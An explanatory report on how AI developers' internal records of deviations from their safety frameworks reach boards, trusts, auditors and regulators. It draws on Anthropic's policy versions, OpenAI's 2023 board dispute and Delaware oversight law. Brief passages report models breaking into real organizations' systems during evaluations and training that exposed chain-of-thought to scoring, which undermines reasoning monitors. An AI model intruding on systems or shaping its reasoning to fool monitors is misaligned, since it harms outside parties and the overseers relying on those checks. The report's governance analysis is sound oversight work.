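# Who sees AI developers' internal noncompliance records: boards, trusts, auditors and regulators

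## What noncompliance records contain and who might read them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, called safety frameworks, on how they will assess and limit severe risks from those models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers sometimes fail to do what their frameworks say. Each failure is a deviation, whether or not it causes harm. A noncompliance record is any internal record of a deviation, whether a staff report, a log entry, an approved exception or an investigation file. These records start out with the staff who carry out the framework or work beside them. There is no settled answer on who else should see them, or whether those readers should get the original entries or something shorter.

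The question matters more now than in 2023, when the frameworks were purely voluntary. They have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

### What a framework promises

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI, Anthropic defined levels of model capability, matched them with safeguards, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It also made procedural promises, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. A company can deviate from either kind of promise, and deviations range in seriousness from finishing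 a test three days late to releasing a model without the safeguards its capabilities call for.

Some of the promises have since loosened. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to follow unilaterally. It describes the aims in the company's safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one is not strictly a deviation, though Anthropic undertakes to report the miss. The policy uses firmer language about the safeguards described in Anthropic's Risk Reports, the public assessments it issues every three to six months. Anthropic says it will keep its practice in line with those descriptions or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", and someone inside the company has to decide which are noteworthy.

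The number of deviations thus depends on which text is used to count them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the fifth version in under five months, took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which its Transparency Hub presents as its means of complying with SB 53 and other legal requirements (Anthropic, 2026). The framework covers cyber offense, but the Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate threshold for it, so the same lapse could be a deviation from one document and not the other.

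### How a deviation enters the record

The simplest way for noncompliance to enter the record is through a staff report. An employee notices that a team skipped a step and reports it, either by name or anonymously (Anthropic has a channel for both), and the company investigates. If the company finds the report correct, it is a substantiated report. The file then holds an allegation, some evidence and the company's own finding.

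Monitoring software produces a different kind of entry, which doesn't depend on an employee noticing or complaining. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, 2026, describes extending monitoring to most internal use of the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The company was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than its rules require. A monitoring alert can show quite precisely when a lapse happened, but it will seldom explain why.

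An exception request creates a record before the deviation occurs. A team asks permission to skip or postpone something the framework calls for, a manager agrees, and the approval goes on file. The people involved may not see this as a failure, so it is easy to overlook later. But if the framework called for a test by a certain date and the test did not happen, that is still a deviation, even with approval.

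Internal reviews pick up some of what is left. In October 2024 Anthropic looked back over the first year of its policy and found four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on the page where it logs changes to the policy:

- It had completed its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy without amending the policy, which on one reading required an amendment.
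- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best.
- Its tests in one domain did not establish the safety margin for further scaling that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance, which suggests that its earlier records were patchy. It changed the rule behind the first shortfall, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because rushed testing gives worse results. Deviations before and after that change are therefore measured against different rules.

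Some failures leave no record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one from the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models worked through platforms whose traffic carried a flag meant for internal use. The flag switched off both the logging and the filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models this way. It is debatable whether this was strictly a deviation, since Anthropic's current policy allows exemptions from the filters for trusted users. But outside vendors had vetted these people, and by Anthropic's own account many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker. An outsider with complete access to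 the noncompliance log during those eleven months would have found nothing about the failure.

### Deviations and incidents

Some laws require companies to report incidents, which are events that did harm or plainly threatened to. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, lists tracking and reporting serious incidents among the duties that the EU AI Act places on providers of the most advanced models. A deviation is a broken promise, such as an evaluation that runs three days over its deadline. That delay hurts nobody and would not ordinarily trigger a reporting duty. Most deviations are probably like this and so fall outside incident-reporting laws.

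The lapse on the contractor platforms was large but caused no known harm. After discovering the gap, Anthropic ran a model over every message that people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, The Next Web reports. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is decent evidence, but it relies on the model's initial screening, and the people who checked the result worked for the company that had made the mistake.

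A company can also have an incident without breaking any promise in its framework. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. These would be incidents even if every step of the evaluations had followed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

A near miss, an event that could have become a serious incident but did not, falls between the two. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. These included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, which was reachable without the biological filters for roughly two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic closed the opening the day it learned of it, and that nobody took model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model) or reached customer data. A law triggered by harm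 could easily miss such a case, but a reader could learn a good deal about the company's controls from the record of it.

### What each reader can do

Executives can act fastest. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with a model, so if they learn of a deviation, they can hold back a launch or find staff for an overdue test. But they may also have made the decision that the record gives reason to question.

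A board of directors can dismiss those executives. It can also withhold consent where the company's rules require it. Anthropic, for example, needs board approval to change its policy. A board's weakness is that it gets most of its information from management.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is separate from the shareholders. It elects members of the board and is to appoint a majority of them over time. The policy does not let it order a test or remove an executive, so the Trust influences management mainly through the directors it picks. The Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors impose similar risks anyway, both the Trust and the board must approve the report.

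An auditor or other outside reviewer can issue an opinion and, if the terms of the engagement allow, publish it. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did so in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR received non-public material from Anthropic and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR could not require Anthropic to act on this opinion, so its effect depends on readers such as directors, employees, customers and officials. METR was also judging an argument about risk rather than conducting a compliance review, in which an outside party checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Anthropic promises a compliance review roughly once a year, limited to procedure.

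Regulators can fine a developer or restrict what it offers, within the limits of the statute. In the European Union, the regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. A legislator who only writes a letter has much less power. US Rep. Casar's office (2026) sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about the three break-ins. It listed questions the company had not fully answered, including what period and which models the 141,006 runs covered and whether Anthropic could affirm that there had been no other cases.

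These powers require different information. A regulator that wants to fine a company has to prove a particular case, with dates and documents. A board deciding whether to keep an executive needs to know who approved what. The Trust mainly decides who should sit on the board, so a pattern over several quarters may be more useful to it than any single file.

### An invented quarter

The form of the information matters as much as the reader, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a developer has a log of deviations for July to September with 48 entries, down from 50 in the quarter before. In late June the team responsible for a safeguard, a filter against requests about biological weapons, had permission to postpone a required test until July 2. It then asked for ten more days, and kept asking. Nine of the 48 entries extend the same postponement. Four of them, all invented, might look like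 this:

| Entry | Date | What the entry records | Reason given | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | July 2 | Team moves filter test to July 12 | Test data not ready | Head of safeguards |
| 7 | July 12 | Team moves filter test to July 22 | Two testers on leave | Head of safeguards |
| 29 | August 21 | Team moves filter test to August 31 | Model launch takes priority | Head of safeguards |
| 46 | September 20 | Team moves filter test to September 30 | Test data not ready | Head of safeguards |

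The raw record consists of the original entries, with their dates, people, evidence and follow-up. Anyone who reads it through, or just sorts it by subject, sees that the company did not test the filter all quarter, that one manager signed every extension, and that the reason given in July was given again in September.

A trend report gives counts or rates over time, without the individual cases. Here the counts are 50 and then 48, a fall of 4 percent, and a director who sees only those figures will reasonably take them for a small improvement. If an analyst tidies the data by merging the nine extensions into one matter, the report becomes more misleading, because the total drops to 40 and the quarter looks even better. A trend report could reveal the problem if it included, for instance, the age of the oldest open exception, but someone would have to think of that measure beforehand.

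Someone inside the developer writes a summary by selecting or condensing records. Suppose this one describes the quarter's three "material" cases: an evaluation that used an outdated version of a model, a contractor who kept access after a contract ended, and a safety assessment that reached the executives after a launch. The summary leaves out the filter test, but that doesn't mean anyone hid it. Each extension was a ten-day delay that a manager had approved, so an honest author who considers the nine entries one at a time will judge none of them material.

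Anthropic's disclosures describe a fault that came back. Some of its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. That only works if training does not reward the model for how its reasoning looks, but several times the training process exposed the reasoning to scoring by mistake. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's estimates of the share of training episodes affected: 0.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview, 1.4 percent for Opus 4.7, 0.27 percent for Opus 4.8, and 2.7 percent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rate fell after Mythos Preview, then rose tenfold after Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that it had believed almost all the sources of the exposure were gone, and had then found more. A record of such a fault has to include the failed repairs,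 which a table of rates does not show.

### Two considerations that pull apart

The first reason to give outsiders the raw record is that the people who write a summary may be the people it concerns. In the invented quarter, the head of safeguards approved all nine extensions and is also a natural choice to draft the section on safeguards for the board. Even acting in good faith, someone who thought a delay harmless in July is likely to think so again in October when choosing which cases are material. A reader can't check for this from the summary alone.

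However, a log depends on staff being willing to write things down, and they may record less if they expect outsiders to read it. An engineer who knows that a regulator will see every line may settle a ten-day delay in conversation, or describe it so blandly that the entry is useless to colleagues as well. Withholding names might ease the worry, but it would also hide that the same manager signed each time. Evidence of how strong the effect is has to come from places that have tried outside access, and nuclear plants, drug makers and airlines have much longer experience of it than AI developers do.

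A fall in recording would also be hard to detect, because on a trend report it looks like better compliance. If the invented developer opened its log to a regulator and the next quarter had 30 entries instead of 48, the regulator could not tell from the number alone whether the company had deviated less often or had stopped recording some of its deviations.

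## OpenAI, 2022 to 2023: what directors say they were not told

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, on November 17, 2023, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Within a week Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were off the board. Part of the dispute was about safety reviews. Some of the directors say that management told them reviews had happened when they hadn't, or didn't tell them that a model had been released without one, which they found out by accident.

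The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft, was responsible for the reviews and was meant to approve models and new features before release. OpenAI had no published safety framework until December 2023, so skipping a DSB review before then broke an internal rule but was not a deviation in the strict sense. A director trying to find out whether staff follow the rules faces the same difficulty in either case.

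### What the directors say happened

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Helen Toner, a director who worked at CSET, asked for the documentation and learned that the DSB had approved only one. This account comes from *The Optimist* (2025) by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who relied on insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from the book, and TBPN Digest (2025) repeat the account but don't independently confirm it.

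Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB had evaluated the model. This episode is better supported, because Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described it in court in May 2026, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set a strong precedent before its technology became more powerful.

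Hagey also reports that nobody told the board about the missing approval for the India test. One independent director heard about it only when an employee stopped them in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, had mentioned it.

A third episode, from 2023, concerns what an executive says she was told about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to bypass the safety board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports her broader complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else the opposite.

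In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left directors unable to judge how well those processes worked. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that by the end "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Tasha McCauley, who also voted to fire Altman, gave similar testimony by video. Piedmont Exedra reports that she had thought OpenAI's nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

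### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's main answer is an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. A special committee of the new board hired the firm in December 2023, and it reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the committee reported that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It said the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. WilmerHale also faulted the old board for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

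The sentence about product safety does little to refute Toner, though people often cite it for that purpose. She complained that directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, and WilmerHale did find a loss of trust. The firm also concluded that the board's public statement on the day of the firing accurately described its reasons. The finding about product safety does count against a popular version of the story, in which the board fired Altman because it had discovered a dangerous model.

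The summary does not mention the three enhancements or the India test, so it does not settle whether either happened as Hagey describes. OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODAloop, 2024), so outsiders have to trust a summary, much as the directors did in 2022. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, and Larry Summers had joined only after the firing and had no part in the original events, but they arrived under the deal that brought Altman back.

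Altman wrote in March 2024 that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the situation with "more grace and care". Toner says he lied to other directors to push her out after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that he thought Altman had a pattern of lying, but also that he considered it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish that paper and at one point supported removing Toner.

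The evidence came up in court in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission, and his lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility on the stand, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The trial did not resolve the dispute about the safety reviews. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the advisory jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict.

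### Which record would have told the board

The records that would have informed the directors were probably mundane. The table lists the most likely ones, though who held them is partly inferred from the DSB's joint structure.

| Episode | How directors heard of it | Record that would have settled it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 enhancements | Altman said the DSB had approved all three | The DSB's decision on each enhancement | OpenAI and Microsoft |
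| GPT-4 test in India | An employee mentioned it in a hallway | A list of live tests, to compare with the DSB's decisions | Microsoft for the tests, both companies for the decisions |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Sutskever sent them Murati's screenshots | The DSB's decision and the lawyers' written advice | OpenAI |

A one-page list of decisions would have been enough for the enhancements. Toner found the discrepancy by asking for the paperwork, which she could do only because she already knew there was something to ask about.

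The India test is a harder case, because a log of DSB decisions has no entry for a review that nobody requested. A director could have read the whole log and found nothing wrong. To catch the lapse, someone had to compare the log with a list of the models that were actually running, and another company held part of that information. This limits the value of raw records, since directors need access to both the log and the list, and someone on their side with time to compare them.

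Even a complete set of approvals would not have shown the board whether the reviews were any good. Lopatto (2026) reports that Toner, in her deposition, described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, recalls in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the outside testing group had only about 30 members, half of them engaged. He was worried enough to approach a director himself, though his account is one tester's view of one project.

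In the GPT-4 Turbo episode, directors got raw material through a private channel. In 2023 the independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would end the discussions. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", a reference to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati.

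OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever about this in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* weakens the case for treating the memo as solid evidence. He had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. His memo suggested that directors talk to certain people, but he never discussed with the directors whether any of them had. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that a secondhand report should lead to further investigation.

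The memo included screenshots and names, as a raw record might, but it was closer to a summary. One executive had supplied most of the evidence, and another had arranged it to support a conclusion he already held. The DSB's own file would have been shorter and much harder to dispute.

### The case for direct access

The case for direct access starts with the board's job of choosing and evaluating the chief executive, which it cannot do fairly if he decides what it learns about his conduct. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury at Musk's trial that this job is among a nonprofit board's most important. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume that its version of the facts was true. On that assumption, he said, a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without its safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe.

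If a board only needs to know about danger, management can reasonably leave harmless lapses like the India test out of what it sends the board. But if the board also needs to know whether executives follow the rules and report honestly, those lapses are informative, and management is badly placed to filter them.

The decent arguments against showing directors a full log are reasons to give them staff and an orderly way to investigate, but they seem weak as reasons to let management choose which records directors see. Directors are part-time. According to TBPN Digest, Toner and McCauley felt they lacked the technical depth to judge the risks of OpenAI's models, and the board spent a year deadlocked over which safety expert to add. A board like that could be overwhelmed by a full log. It could also overreact to one, and Sutskever thinks the 2023 board rushed the firing because it was inexperienced.

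Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that, in their experience, self-governance of the kind OpenAI had tried "will not suffice" without regulation. Their board had used its power to dismiss the chief executive, but he returned within days.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Directors also have a legal reason to want information. OpenAI, like most large American companies, has its legal home in Delaware, where courts hold that directors owe a duty of oversight. The doctrine takes its name from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for getting important information to them. In a later case, *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court set out two ways to breach the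 duty:

1. Directors utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls.
2. They set one up, but then consciously fail to monitor it, which includes ignoring warnings ("red flags") that reach them.

Both require bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. The *Caremark* judge called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the first kind of claim. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass such reports on. The company complied with some food regulations, and managers talked to the board about general operations. Delaware's Supreme Court held that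 this was not board-level oversight of a risk that was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and let the case proceed.

The *Boeing* decision of 2021 applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and no channel for employees' safety complaints to reach it, and that managers reported on safety only when they chose to. A Delaware judge allowed claims of both kinds to go forward, the second because the board had allegedly treated the first crash as a public relations problem. The directors' side then settled for $237.5 million. Both rulings came before trial, so no court found that the allegations in either case were true.

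A lawyer could apply this to an AI developer by arguing that, if severe risks from its models are mission critical, the board needs regular information about them whether or not management chooses to share it. But both decisions involved for-profit companies with shareholders who could sue. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders in 2022, and state attorneys general were mainly responsible for enforcing its directors' duties. OpenAI's business has since become a public benefit corporation with shareholders, which makes such a suit easier to imagine.

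The duty has an awkward side effect, because a plaintiff who says that directors ignored a warning has to show that the warning reached them. In the invented quarter, a director who read the full log would have seen a red flag and would have to act on the filter test, while a colleague who saw only the trend report would have received no warning. Shareholders can also demand to inspect some board papers before they sue, so a raw record in a director's folder may later become evidence.

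*Marchand* rules out the crudest response, having no reporting system, but does much less to prevent a thin one. Courts mostly leave the design to directors, so a tidy quarterly summary from management may satisfy the requirement to have a system while keeping most red flags from the board. It is unclear how many directors actually think this way. Successful claims are rare, and deliberately refusing to look can itself be evidence of bad faith. Still, the law pushes directors more firmly to have a reporting system than to make it detailed.

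### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI gave its board a formal role in release decisions soon after Altman's firing. Under rules published in December 2023, a preparedness team would send monthly reports to an internal safety advisory group, which would then send recommendations to Altman and the board, according to The Edge Singapore. Altman and his team could decide on a release, and the board could reverse their decision. The analysis would therefore pass through two groups of employees before it reached directors. In March 2024, OpenAI added an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, but did not say in its announcement who would read the reports.

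Later that spring the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on the risks of powerful AI (Nover, *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*). Altman was a member at first but later stepped down. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the four-person committee, which can ask OpenAI to delay a model until the company takes specific precautions.

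The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its corporate restructuring. Fortune (2025) reports that under the memorandum with California, Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit's, though he may attend all of the for-profit board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. Separating him from the for-profit board makes sense, but his right to information covers only what that board receives. If management had told that board that the DSB had approved three enhancements, Kolter would have heard the same thing.

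The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, partly fills this gap. It lets the committee require reports and information from management, which could include original files. OpenAI also commits to tracking and investigating possible noncompliance and correcting what it substantiates. It does not commit to sending each substantiated case to directors, so a committee member has to know enough to ask, as Toner did about the enhancements. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised its board quarterly updates.

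Outsiders have little way to check how often the committee asks or what it does with the answers. Kolter would not tell Fortune whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

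## Anthropic: what goes to the board and what goes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board of directors gets quarterly updates on staff reports of possible noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gets the company's Risk Reports and regular briefings, but Anthropic has not promised it anything from those staff reports.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its promises to the board and the Trust, and a separate noncompliance policy sets out how staff report a suspected deviation. Anthropic released the latest edition of the noncompliance policy internally in February 2026 and published it on March 24. Anthropic often revises the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the wording of version 3.4 may not last long.

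### The path of one report

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic notices a case like the filter test in the invented quarter, where a manager has postponed a required test nine times and nobody has run it. Anthropic lists three channels for employees to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A post in the forum might get the test run sooner, but Anthropic would have no clear duty to treat it as a noncompliance report.

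The engineer may not be sure that the postponements break any rule, and may want to ask before accusing a manager. The February policy added a way to ask informally. But an informal conversation does not count as a report, and Anthropic's promises to investigate, document its findings and update the board apply only once it receives a report. If somebody reassures the engineer and the matter ends there, the board may never hear of it. Of all the routes, this one lets a deviation be dropped with the least documentation. The informal route is probably still worth having, since some people who would never file a report will ask a question.

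Employees can file a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that the hotline runs on NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool. Employees can use the hotline from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic, and a password lets them return to add documents or answer questions without giving their names.

According to AIWI, Anthropic explicitly limits the reporting policy to suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, and handles violations of law and other misconduct under policies it had not published. A report that staff had skipped a cyber evaluation could therefore fall outside the channel if only the company's Frontier Compliance Framework required that evaluation. Anthropic wrote the reporting policy for employees and directors, but AIWI reads it as also covering research partners and organizations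 that evaluate models.

A case manager receives the report and passes it to the RSO or another senior leader. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. The choice matters because the RSO has a stake in many possible complaints and also interprets the policy. An RSO who had read the policy as allowing the postponements could conclude that there was no deviation.

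Anthropic then investigates the report and documents both the report and its findings. If the report is substantiated, the company promises to fix the problem. It promises to notify the board promptly only if the report also involves a material safety risk. A report about the filter test would easily be substantiated, but whether the test involved a material safety risk is a matter of judgment. The company could argue that it did not, because nobody had misused the model and every extension was short.

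A case that fails either condition waits for the quarterly update. Anthropic promises that this update will cover reports of potential noncompliance "whether substantiated or not", so directors should hear of the engineer's report within about three months even if the investigation dismissed it. This is valuable because a director may well want to check management's decision to dismiss a report.

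However, Anthropic leaves the form of the update open. It could give directors the case file, describe the case in a paragraph, or tell them only that staff filed seven reports and the company substantiated two. From those numbers alone, directors would not learn that a biological weapons filter had gone untested. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law gives directors broad rights to inspect company records. A director could therefore probably get the file but, as with Toner's request for the DSB's paperwork, would first need a reason to ask.

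### Reports about the people in charge

Version 3.4 requires at least one board member to receive any report about the RSO's own conduct. Under the noncompliance policy's ordinary process, a report may go no further than executives until the quarterly update.

The rule is also firmer than the one in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. Under that version, anonymous reports went to the RSO, and Anthropic committed to creating a way to escalate complaints about the RSO to one or more directors. An escalated report reaches a director only after other people have handled it. A director who receives the report at the start can compare the original with the investigation's later findings.

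Someone still has to recognize that the report is about the RSO. If the engineer complains that the head of safeguards keeps postponing a test, and the RSO knew and did nothing, the complaint might follow the ordinary route.

Anthropic makes no equivalent promise for reports about the chief executive, although he and the RSO together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. An executive outside the RSO's line of command probably answers to the chief executive, who also sits on the board that receives the quarterly updates. At OpenAI, the directors doubted the chief executive's account of the safety reviews. A rule like Anthropic's would not have guaranteed that a complaint about him reached an independent director.

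### How the promise to the board changed

Under version 2.2, the RSO, who was responsible for carrying out the policy, had to "regularly update the Board of Directors on substantial cases of noncompliance and overall trends". The RSO also had to notify directors promptly of any noncompliance that posed a material risk, and a footnote allowed cases with minimal added risk to go into quarterly summary reports. Anthropic introduced the present wording in version 3.0, in February 2026, and kept it in version 3.4.

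Version 3.4's wording would work better in the hypothetical quarter. Under version 2.2, the board would probably have seen only a small fall in the number of deviations, because nobody considered any single extension substantial. Under version 3.4, a single report from the engineer should appear in the update, even if the company thought the report was mistaken.

Anthropic narrowed the promise in another respect. In version 2.2, it said it would track and investigate "any reported or otherwise identified potential instances of noncompliance". In version 3.4, its duties to investigate, document and update the board all concern reports submitted through a process for staff. If monitoring software, an internal review or a tip from an outsider revealed the untested filter, the noncompliance clause would not clearly require anyone to tell the directors, even if the risk was material. The RSO previously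 had to notify the board of material noncompliance, however the company learned of it, but the list of the RSO's duties no longer includes this.

Anthropic may well tell its board about such cases anyway, and directors who take their duty of oversight seriously have reason to insist on it. But the gap could grow as software finds a larger share of deviations. Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behavior by employees and models. Those logs would be a far larger raw record than any collection of staff reports. The company plans to publish the status of this work and its noteworthy findings in Risk Reports.

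Anthropic also dropped its version 2.2 commitment to periodically release information to the public about internal reports of potential noncompliance. In version 3.4, it says only that it may give public notice of a substantiated report involving a material safety risk. The public now learns of deviations mainly through Risk Reports.

### What the Trust is and what it receives

Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023 with five trustees. Paul Christiano was an AI alignment researcher, and Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson ran organizations in policy research, global health and philanthropy. Matheny and Christiano left within a year, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in 2025. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

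The Trust's power to elect and remove directors comes from a special class of shares, and Anthropic designed that power to grow in stages. The first director the Trust chose, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed a year later. The shares also entitle the Trust to notice of certain corporate actions that could significantly alter the company. This right would cover an action such as a merger, but not a missed safety test.

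The Trust relies on the Responsible Scaling Policy for safety information. Under version 2.2, Anthropic shared its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards with the board and the Trust before deploying the model. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve a Risk Report, then promptly share it with the board and the Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback on it. The trustees could not veto a deployment under the old arrangement, but they could object beforehand. They now get a formal say in advance only in the unusual case where Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with its competitors' risks.

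Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust powers over external reviews. Before then, Anthropic had only consulted the Trust on the choice of reviewers. A review can cover all or part of a Risk Report and may be public or private. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly on model training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses, though the policy sets no schedule.

The table shows what Anthropic promises each reader in version 3.4.

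| Record | Board | Trust | Staff | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report of possible noncompliance | Quarterly update, substantiated or not | Nothing promised | The recipients of the report | Nothing promised |
| Substantiated report involving a material safety risk | Prompt notice | Nothing promised | The recipients of the report | Notice if Anthropic chooses |
| Report about the RSO's conduct | At least one director receives it | Nothing promised | Any other recipients | Nothing promised |
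| Risk Report, including noteworthy deviations | The underlying report | The underlying report | Unredacted for at least 200 employees, minimally redacted for all regular-clearance staff | Redacted version |
| Internal feedback on a Risk Report | Yes | Yes | Nothing promised | Nothing promised |
| Safety roadmap | Yes | Yes | All full-time employees | Redacted version |
| Briefings on training, evaluations and safeguards | Nothing promised | Regular | Nothing promised | Nothing promised |

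Anthropic names only the board in its noncompliance clause. The Trust could still hear about a staff report in a briefing, from a director it elected, or through a Risk Report if the deviation was noteworthy enough to include. But none of these routes obliges Anthropic to show the trustees the case.

Risk Reports can also be slow to reveal a deviation. Each one covers Anthropic's models and activities up to a cutoff date no more than 30 days before publication, and the next may follow as much as six months later. A deviation that happened the day after the cutoff could take about seven months to appear in a report. It might come up sooner in a briefing, but only if someone at Anthropic chose to mention it.

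Anthropic relies on employees who read the unredacted report to object if the published version omits something important. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share the unredacted report with all regular-clearance staff. Version 3.4 of the policy reduced this to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

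### Deviations in published Risk Reports

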